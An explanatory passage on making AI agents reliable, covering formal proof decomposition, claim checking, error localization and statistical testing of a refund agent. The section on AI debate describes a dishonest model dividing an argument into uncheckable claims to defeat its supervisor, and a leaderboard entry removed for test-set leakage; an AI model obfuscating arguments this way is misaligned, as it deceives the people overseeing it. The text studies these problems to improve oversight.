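An engineer can check the implication once by comparing the code that combines the five answers with the written policy. If the policy also excludes clearance items and the code does not, five right answers can still lead to a wrong refund.

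### Why checking the parts saves attempts

Mathematical proof can meet all three conditions. Mathematicians often divide a proof into lemmas, smaller statements that together lead to the theorem. In a formal language such as Lean, a program can check the proof of each lemma and check that the lemmas imply the theorem.

Suppose a proof needs five lemmas and a model has a 30% chance of proving each one per attempt. If it has to write the whole proof at once, it succeeds with probability 0.3^5 = 0.24% and needs about 412 attempts on average. If Lean checks each lemma separately and the harness keeps the proofs that pass, the model needs an average of 3.3 attempts per lemma, or about 17 in total, each shorter than a whole proof.

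Dividing a proof into lemmas saves work only if the checker is reliable and the lemmas are true. If the checker sometimes accepted invalid proofs, the harness would keep mistakes as well as successes, and no number of attempts will prove a false lemma.

### From proof sketches to checked lemmas

Since at least 2022, language models have written proof outlines for other programs to complete. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues used Codex to sketch proofs, and a conventional proof-search program called Sledgehammer filled in the steps. Later systems replaced Sledgehammer with provers, which are language models trained to write formal proofs.

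Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, combined a prover with a general-purpose model that plans the proof. Their system works like this:

1. The prover makes four attempts at the whole theorem. If Lean accepts one, the work is finished.
2. Otherwise, the general model searches Lean's mathematical library for useful results, writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a formal sketch. Each lemma in the sketch has a placeholder that Lean temporarily accepts instead of a proof.
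3. The model rewrites each lemma as a separate theorem and writes a main proof that uses these theorems. Lean checks that the main proof would be complete if the lemmas were true.
4. The prover makes four attempts at each lemma. If they all fail, the general model judges whether the lemma is true and properly stated. If it finds a fault, it revises the sketch.
5. If the lemma seems sound, the general model tries to write a short proof itself, using Lean's error messages. If that fails too, the system divides the lemma into smaller ones, down to five levels.

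Lean checks the assembly before the system spends much effort on the lemmas, so the system doesn't prove five lemmas and then find that they don't imply the theorem. The general model's assessment in the fourth step can be wrong, but a mistake only wastes work, because Lean still checks the final proof.

One of their examples asks for the positive whole number n that makes 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n a whole number. DeepSeek's largest prover, with 671 billion parameters, had failed to prove the answer in more than 8,000 attempts. Varambally and colleagues' system divided the proof roughly as follows:

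- The sum equals (41n + 42)/(42n).
- Because this is a whole number, 41n + 42 = k × 42n for some whole number k.
- k cannot be 0, because the left side is positive. It cannot be 2 or more, because 84n is already larger than 41n + 42. So k is 1.
- Therefore 42n = 41n + 42, and n = 42.

Each lemma takes a few lines of school algebra, and a much smaller prover could handle them. The hard part was finding the lemmas.

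### How much the division added

The miniF2F benchmark has 244 test problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions. Varambally and colleagues tested two provers on these problems, running each prover alone and with different general models that divided the problems into parts.

| Method | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prover alone, 4 attempts | 74.6% | 61.3% |
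| Prover alone, 8,192 attempts | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| Divided by gpt-oss-120b | 90.8% | Not tested |
| Divided by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Divided by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% |

The best system beats four attempts by 24.6 points and 8,192 attempts by 7.0. The comparison with 8,192 attempts seems fairer, since the system often makes hundreds of model calls on problems it has to divide. With DeepSeek's small prover, the system still beats 8,192 attempts by 23.4 points. At that prover's average length of 443 tokens, 8,192 failed attempts use about 3.6 million tokens. The system averaged 2.2 million on the problems it divided, but most of those tokens came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs far more per token than a 7-billion-parameter model.

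Gemini contributed by dividing problems as well as by writing proofs. Working alone, it proved 49.1% of the problems with 16,384 attempts at each. In one test, Varambally and colleagues allowed it only to divide problems for the prover, not to prove lemmas itself. The system then needed more levels of division to do comparably well, but it still improved with each level.

*Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) describes Delta Prover, which uses a general model and no specialised prover. The model writes a proof sketch, Lean checks it, and the model revises it in response to errors. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16,384 calls, it solved 95.9% of the problems, almost twice as many as Gemini did with the same number of independent attempts. The comparison does not separate the benefit of dividing the proof from the benefit of Lean's error messages.

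In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) had the general model DeepSeek-V3 divide problems into parts for a 7-billion-parameter prover. The two models solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems, almost as many as the 671-billion-parameter prover the project produced (91.0%). But the researchers had used these problems in training, so the result is weak evidence of performance on new ones. Their clearest evidence for division is that it produced complete proofs for hundreds of problems that the small prover could not solve whole. They used these proofs to train the larger prover.

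How well a problem is divided matters more when the problem is harder. On PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from an undergraduate competition, Varambally and colleagues' system solved 70.0% when Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the problems and 13.3% when gpt-oss-120b did. Without any division, the prover had solved 13.4% of a slightly smaller set when it was allowed to correct its errors. The researchers did not track how much computation went into the repeated runs that produced the 70.0%, so some of the gap may reflect extra computation. In a later run with Gemini and one attempt per problem, successful proofs took an average of 24.4 million tokens.

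These systems are about a year old, and miniF2F now leaves little room to measure improvement. The gap between the two general models is the more lasting finding. A perfect checker rejected false proofs from both versions, but it could not produce useful lemmas.

### Lemmas that leave something out

A lemma can be false because the model dropped part of the context when it took the lemma out of the larger proof. Varambally and colleagues list missing conditions as a common fault. In the example above, 41n + 42 is less than 84n only when n is at least 1, so without that condition the lemma would be false for n = 0.

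Translating a statement into a formal language can also change its meaning. In Lean, subtracting or dividing natural numbers gives a natural number, so 2 − 3 and 1/3 are both 0. A lemma that looks right to a mathematician may therefore be unprovable. In a proof system, such mistakes cause the proof attempt to fail rather than produce a false result, provided the original theorem was formalized correctly.

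A shop has no such safeguard. If the agent turns "Was the kettle damaged when it arrived?" into "Was the item damaged?", a check may confirm damage to another item in the same order. The harness should attach the order number and item number to every sub-question, and the code that combines the answers should verify that they are all about the same item.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The harness can also divide factual text into separate claims. Suppose the refund agent writes, "You bought the kettle on 3 May and it arrived on 6 May. You have 30 days to return it, and we will refund £40 to your card." The harness can check the purchase date, delivery date, time limit, amount and payment method individually against the shop's records.

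As with other verifiers, checking sub-questions works best when the facts come from outside the model. In Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, a model writes questions about its own answer and then revises the answer without outside feedback. The model may catch slips this way, but it can also repeat a misreading.

Even with good sources, a long answer is more likely to contain an undetected error. Suppose 95% of the agent's claims are right, and the check accepts 98% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones. If the harness sends only messages in which it accepts every claim, the results are:

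| Claims in the message | Messages that pass | Passed messages with no wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 94.8% |
| 20 | 29.6% | 80.8% |

The check is equally accurate in every row, but a longer message gives it more chances to miss something. Most of the 20-claim messages also fail, often because of a single claim. The harness can remove or correct the failed claims instead of discarding the message, which is the main practical advantage over judging the message as a whole.

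A message can mislead even if every claim in it is true. If the customer has to send the kettle back first, the message above leaves out something she needs to know, and checking its claims will not reveal the omission. The harness needs a separate list of what every refund message must contain. Removing a false claim can also create an omission, for instance if an important condition in the same sentence is removed with it.

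### Finding the step where reasoning went wrong

Because later steps of an argument build on earlier ones, the harness needs to find the first error and not just any error.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested whether models find their own mistakes more easily when they reason in separate steps. They asked the model for one observation, calculation or deduction at a time and numbered these steps. When the final answer was wrong, the model had to identify the first faulty step. The harness then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

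The tests covered eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When the model reasoned in numbered steps, 60% to 80% of the deletions left no errors behind. When it reasoned in continuous text and had to quote the faulty passage, only 30% to 45% did. The next attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed if no errors were left.

Three other models, rather than people, identified the first error in each case. They agreed exactly on the faulty step in only 51% of cases, and when they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest step named. The comparison between numbered steps and continuous text is therefore more reliable than the percentage for either format.

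Finding the step was also easier than knowing when to look for one. With a perfect check of the final answer, the method raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points, but the check stopped the process as soon as an answer was right, so extra attempts alone would have brought some improvement. When the models judged their own answers, the process made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and fixed only 6.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, any model that starts with more than about 36% accuracy ends up less accurate.

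Taking nine verdicts instead of one did not solve this. Even when the model revised an answer only after all nine verdicts were "wrong", it changed 6.0% of right answers to wrong ones and corrected 3.5% of wrong ones. It helped to return to the original answer whenever the model could not identify a faulty step or ran out of attempts. With this rule, the method generally corrected more answers than it made wrong, and it beat Chain-of-Verification on every model except the smallest.

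### Errors that appear late

An error may become visible only several steps after it arises. Suppose an order arrived in two parcels, the first on 3 March and the second, with the kettle, on 10 March. The refund agent takes 3 March as the delivery date. It correctly calculates that a 30-day period from 3 March ended on 2 April, and concludes that the customer's request of 5 April is too late. Then it reads that she unpacked the kettle on the day it came, 10 March. A checker that compares each step only with earlier ones may reject this last step, although the mistake is in the first.

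Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, prove that such a checker cannot always tell where a chain of reasoning first breaks down, because two chains can look the same to it and break at different points. Their method, PRO, also looks forward:

1. For each step, a language model judges whether the step follows from what came before and whether the next step can build on it.
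2. If a step passes the backward check and fails the forward one, PRO divides that part of the reasoning more finely and checks it again.
3. PRO draws up a list of up to five steps that might contain the original error. It rewrites each one and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.
4. The language model weighs these results and chooses the most likely source.

GoV checks each block of reasoning only against the earlier blocks. On 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, PRO's rate of locating the first error was at most 5.8 points higher than GoV's, and with one of the four models it was no higher. The difference was larger on 450 chains of medical reasoning, in which a wrong early diagnosis can lead to a series of plausible statements.

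| Model | First errors located, GoV → PRO | Correct chains accepted, GoV → PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6% → 40.0% | 81.8% → 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.9% → 38.2% | 80.4% → 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8% → 42.2% | 59.1% → 48.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% → 27.1% | 88.4% → 86.7% |

PRO located more errors with every model but also rejected more correct chains. If one chain in five contained an error, more than half of the chains PRO flagged with Qwen2.5-32B would be correct, even if it flagged every wrong one. Both methods also scored lower on longer versions of an arithmetic task, with PRO falling from 98.4% at the smallest size to 56.5% at the largest and GoV from 99.4% to 46.6%.

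The harness may not need to look for inconsistencies if it can check a step against a fact from outside the reasoning. For example, if it looks up which parcel contained the kettle, it catches the wrong date at the step where the agent writes it. Looking for inconsistencies is more useful for steps that no record covers, and the results above suggest using it to decide what a person should review, not to approve or reject refunds.

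### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

So far, the parts have been easier to check than the whole. They can also be harder to check, either by accident or because someone intends it.

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise systems whose work is too complex for people to check. One model defends an answer and another attacks it. The defender divides its argument into claims, the attacker picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a large code change that narrows to a disagreement about which version of a software library is in use, which a person can settle without reading the rest of the code.

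In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a weakness of this approach that they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest defender can divide an easy question into parts that neither side can answer. The problem also arose in experiments without anyone deliberately creating it.

Testing whether a number is prime is one example. A fast test can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, but if the number is the product of two large primes, no known method can find those primes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Suppose a dishonest defender claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor.

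Exactly one of the ten claims is false. The attacker can tell that one is false, because the fast test has shown that the number has factors, but it cannot tell which. If it guesses, it has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right range. The defender then divides that range into ten more, and after three rounds the attacker has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of having followed the false claim. Otherwise, it has challenged a true claim and loses.

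Here, the ten claims together imply the answer, and anyone can see that the ranges cover every possible factor. The argument fails because nobody can check the individual claims. A judge who accepts any argument in which the attacker finds no fault will accept this one almost every time.

### Answering with probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the attacker should estimate probabilities instead of finding the flaw. They call the defender the prover and the attacker the estimator:

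1. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into claims.
2. The estimator says how likely it is that each claim is true, and how likely each combination is.
3. The prover chooses a claim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen claim. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimate.

The prover gains points in proportion to the size of the error it exposes, but only if it names the right direction. The estimator loses the same number of points.

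For the prime number, the estimator can assign probabilities in which exactly one claim is false, with a 10% chance for each. Under these probabilities, the ten claims can't all be true, so the argument fails. To win points, the prover has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, but it can't locate the factor either. If it picks a range at random, the claim about that range is probably true, and the estimate of 90% is off by only 10 points. In the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

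The paper proves two results under certain assumptions. An honest prover can win if it can answer all the sub-questions and its argument is stable, as explained below. An honest estimator with not much more computing power than a dishonest prover can win against it on average, even if the argument is unstable and its parts are impossible to check.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. For example, if the question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds do, errors in a quarter of those favourable studies would be needed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In the refund example, an approval rests on five sub-answers and a mistake in any one of them can overturn it, so ρ is 5. If each sub-answer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has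 at most a 5% chance of being wrong.

An argument with a thousand essential steps can have a ρ of 1,000. The estimator can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about every step, even if the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because their method cannot distinguish correct arguments of this kind from incorrect ones. The prover has to find a more robust argument, for instance by adding tests to a code change so that the conclusion does not depend on any single test.

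The estimator's computation also grows quickly with the number of claims in each round. Under the paper's upper bound, ten claims could need about 65,000 times as much computation as five, so each round has to use only a few claims. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by the definition of stability. The results are theoretical, and the paper does not test the method on language models.

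A harness can still use the idea that an argument should not pass just because nobody found a flaw. BLACKSWAN, described earlier, looks for evidence against an action and blocks it only if the model confirms a suspicion, so an argument with a hidden flaw would get through. For an expensive refund, the harness could require positive evidence for every condition and treat anything it cannot check as doubtful. If the agent supports "the coffee machine was damaged on arrival" with twenty plausible statements that no record or photo can confirm, the case should go to an employee, even if the statements are consistent.

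## Testing whether the assembled agent is reliable

The refund agent's success rates are calculated from assumed error rates, so a shop cannot rely on them until it has measured its own agent. The table lists the four main figures, which assume that every step is equally hard. The last column shows what happens without that assumption. It uses the earlier voting example, in which the average accuracy is the same but the agent is right only 46.5% of the time at one step.

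| Design | Main assumption | Requests completed, steps equally hard | Requests completed, one hard step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Any error ends the request | 34.9% | 28.2% |
| Closed action space | Blocked proposals spread over the permitted actions in proportion | 52.4% | 42.5% |
| Closed action space and verifier | The verifier accepts 98% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones, with unlimited resampling | 87.4% | 79.5% |
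| Closed action space and voting (k = 3) | Votes are independent, and only one wrong answer competes | 99.7% | 39.6% |

With the hard step, the design with a verifier drops only about eight points, but voting falls from first place to third. The shop therefore needs to measure accuracy at each step before choosing a design.

### What to measure in each part

| Part | Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
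| Model | Share of proposals that are malformed or inadmissible | The harness's logs, with any mask switched off |
| Closed action space | How often the right action was missing from the list | Employees choose the right action before they see the list |
| Verifier | False acceptance and false rejection | Employees label a sample of proposals without seeing the verdicts |
| Retry | Share of attempts accepted, and share of those that are right, by attempt number | Logs and labels |
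| Asking and handing over | Share of requests the agent abandons | Logs, plus a sample to find requests it could have completed |
| Whole agent | Success on one run and on every run, wrong actions taken, cost per correct result | A final check of the shop's records |

Estimating the verifier's error rates may take a larger sample than an engineer expects. If 6.25% of proposals are wrong, 1,000 labelled proposals include only about 62 wrong ones. With so few, a measured false-acceptance rate of 20% could easily reflect a true rate of 10% or 30%. The agent would complete 93.4% of requests at a true rate of 10%, but only 81.7% at 30%.

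Cost per correct result is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of correct results. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) reports the figures needed to calculate this for 555 simulated business tasks, such as handling payments and customer support. Its costs use list prices without discounts for repeated prompts.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost of the whole run | Cost per completed task |
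|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 357 | $2.14 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 448 | $4.77 | $0.011 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 464 | $16.12 | $0.035 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 459 | $191.00 | $0.416 |

GPT-4.1 Nano is the cheapest per completed task but fails the most tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna completes 91 more tasks than Nano for an extra $2.63, or about three cents per additional task. Gemini 3.8 Flash completes 16 more than Luna at about 71 cents each, which is worthwhile only if a failed task costs the business more than 71 cents. These counts come from a single run, so the 16-task gap may be partly luck.

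If every request to the refund agent runs through all ten steps, the design with a verifier needs about 12 model calls per correct request, and voting needs about 34. If the steps are equally hard, voting is still the better choice when avoiding a failed request is worth more than about 190 model calls. These figures don't include running the verifier.

### A final check that the agent never used

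The final check should examine what the agent did as well as what it told the customer. For four of the systems that Banerjee and colleagues tested, grading only the reply would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. In one case, the agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply, its choice of actions and their order all passed their checks, but the customer's loyalty balance ended at 310 points instead of 155.

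It also helps to report forbidden actions separately from task success. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems passed the checks for prohibited behaviour in 91.2% of trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%, so in many trials they did nothing prohibited but still failed the task.

The agent must not see the final check or its answers. In December 2025, the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results because the examples supplied with the agent included tasks from the test set.

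The final check can be wrong too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. The kinds of error listed on *Benchmark*, a page on the study's dashboard, include answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights when the policy did not allow it, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed.

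### Removing one part at a time

To find out what a part contributes, an engineer can remove it and run the agent again on the same requests. This works badly when two parts catch the same mistakes. Suppose the refund agent's verifier rejects every forbidden or malformed proposal, as well as 80% of the permitted but wrong ones:

| | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without closed action space | 34.9% | 87.4% |
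| With closed action space | 52.4% | 87.4% |

Adding the closed action space to the model alone raises the score by 17.5 points. Removing it from the complete agent doesn't lower the score and adds only a few attempts, because the verifier rejects the proposals that the closed action space would have blocked. An engineer who ran only the second test might conclude that the closed action space is useless and remove it. The shop would then depend entirely on the verifier to stop forbidden actions. It is better to test all four combinations of the two parts, or at least to add each part to the simplest agent as well as remove it from the complete one.

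The versions of the agent with and without a part should have the same limits on tokens and attempts. Otherwise, the part may seem useful only because it gives the model more chances, as in some comparisons of repair with resampling. A fair test of voting would let the version without voting use the same 34 calls per request in another way, such as for longer reasoning. It is also useful to compare the part with a dummy, such as the random objections in the JevAct experiments.

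Detecting a small difference between two versions of the agent takes many requests. To reliably detect a fall in success from 87.4% to 84.4%, the shop would need about 2,100 requests per version if it tested each version on different requests. Giving both versions the same requests usually reduces this number, because it removes differences in difficulty between the two sets.

### How many runs a claim needs

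If an agent fails each run independently with probability f, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on f is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. The bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 300 runs and no failures, the shop can therefore claim a failure rate below 1%. Ten perfect runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, though they might look convincing in a demonstration. (The 3/n rule gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n.) To claim a rate below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 perfect runs.

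A good agent can still fail the 300-run test. The voting design, with its calculated failure rate of 0.3%, has only a 41% chance of completing 300 requests without a failure. A longer test can allow some failures and support the same claim:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to claim "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 4 | 913 |

The voting design would pass the last of these tests about 86% of the time. The shop has to choose the number of runs in advance, because an engineer who keeps testing until the results look good can eventually support almost any claim.

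The runs also have to be independent. Running 30 requests ten times each provides much less information than running 300 different requests. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), about 78% of the variance in one agent's scores came from differences between tasks, and the rest came from differences between runs of the same task. At that correlation, 300 runs on 30 requests provide about as much information as 37 independent runs. Even if all 300 succeeded, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 8%.

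Repeating requests is still useful for finding the ones the agent handles unreliably. In the same study, the agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. A single run cannot distinguish those 12 from the 12 it passed only some of the time.

The claim applies only to the version of the agent that the shop tested, on requests like those in the test. If an engineer fixes a mistake and reruns the same requests, the new result is weak evidence of how the agent will handle other requests. The shop also has to restart the count if it switches to a new model or changes the harness.

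### Average success and consistency on benchmarks

When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench in 2024, agents based on models such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of its tasks. In the retail domain, they succeeded on all eight attempts for fewer than 25% of tasks. Scores on these older domains are now much higher. *GRADUS* (2026) reports an average of 90% for Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench.

Newer tasks leave more room for improvement. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking domain in which the agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant policies and for some of its tools. At launch, the best model completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks on average. Giving models the relevant documents raised the best score only to 39.7%, so finding information was only part of the difficulty. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports in an update titled *τ-knowledge* that GPT-5.5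 later reached 37.4%.

The table compares average success with success on every attempt (pass^k) for these and three other benchmarks: the CAR-bench leaderboard for in-car assistants, the business tasks from Banerjee and colleagues, and the workflows from Li and colleagues. The last column shows what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard.

| Tasks and model | Average success | Success on every attempt | If tasks were equally hard |
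|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% (3 attempts) | 73% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 | 86% | 76% (3) | 64% |
| In-car assistant, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% (3) | 30% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% (3) | 31% |
| Business tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% (3) | 62.6% |
| Banking, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4) | 2.0% |
| Business workflows, GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20) | 0.002% |

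In every row, the agent is less consistent than its average suggests but far more consistent than it would be if its failures were spread evenly over the tasks. Failures are concentrated on particular tasks, so an engineer can look for the kinds of request that cause trouble and send those to an employee.

The agent with the highest average success is not always the most consistent. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by the share of tasks solved on all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks with five runs each, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But Astra earned it on all five runs for 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 for only nine. Opus 5.5 would be the better choice if a good verifier is available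 and failures are harmless, and Astra if the agent has only one chance.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency across runs for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task from τ-bench and the general-assistant benchmark GAIA five times. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks every time and never solves the rest therefore scores 1, while an agent that succeeds on four of five runs at every task scores 0.36, although both succeed on 80% of runs overall.

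They conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Their overall reliability score also covers how well an agent handles changed conditions and estimates its own chance of success. Consistency across runs remained low, and smaller models often matched or outperformed larger ones.

An agent can get a high score on these consistency measures by always failing. In *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69, while one with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five, its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36. For a shop that wants correct refunds every time, pass^k is a better measure.

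Stronger models often look more reliable when measured with pass^k. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. Every model solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The strongest models' pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average, while GPT-5.4 mini's was 26.3 points below. On the banking tasks, too, the leading model's pass^4 more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%, while the average rose by less than half.

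Some failures recur on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes a group of 18 tasks on which 11 of 13 agents never succeeded on all three attempts at the same task. GLM-5.3-Flash failed every task in the group on all three attempts.

Customers also phrase the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many were sensitive to harmless changes in the wording of their instructions. The shop's test should therefore include several versions of each request, such as "I want my money back for the kettle" and "please refund the kettle".

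### What a report must disclose

*Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined ten experimental settings from seven studies of systems that fix software bugs. The studies used two benchmarks, Defects4J and SWE-bench, but did not set the same task. Five settings gave the system the exact location of the bug, while others made it find the bug itself. Six returned the output of tests or tools so the system could try again.

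For six settings, the studies did not make clear which files the system could read, and for four, they did not state a common limit on resources. Dai and colleagues chose the studies for variety and required a minimum level of detail, so these figures do not represent the whole field, and other studies may disclose less.

When settings differ, a higher score can show that one complete system solved more problems under its own conditions. It cannot show that its model or method is better. Dai and colleagues list the minimum information a reader needs, which the refund agent's shop could adapt like this:

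| Information | What the shop would report |
|---|---|
| Task and starting information | Source of the requests, the policy, and the records in the first prompt |
| Actions | Every tool, its preconditions, and what the agent can read or change |
| Feedback during a run | The verifier's messages and the maximum number of retries |
| Final check | What it compares, who labelled the answers, and confirmation that the agent never saw them |
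| System | Model version, sampling settings, number of votes, and limits on tokens, calls, time and money |
| Records of the runs | Dates, software versions, random seeds and logs |
| Meaning of success | Whether the refund only passed automatic checks or an employee also reviewed it |

For an agent that talks to customers, the report should also name any model that played the customer, since changing that model removed JevAct's gain on the Telecom tasks. It should give the number of different requests and the number of runs for each, because 300 runs could mean 300 requests run once each or 30 requests run ten times each.

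The success rate also depends on which runs are excluded. Banerjee and colleagues allow runs to be excluded for faults in the testing system, but count a run as a failure if the agent calls a tool that does not exist or never finishes. If a shop excluded every request that timed out, it could report a higher success rate without helping any more customers.
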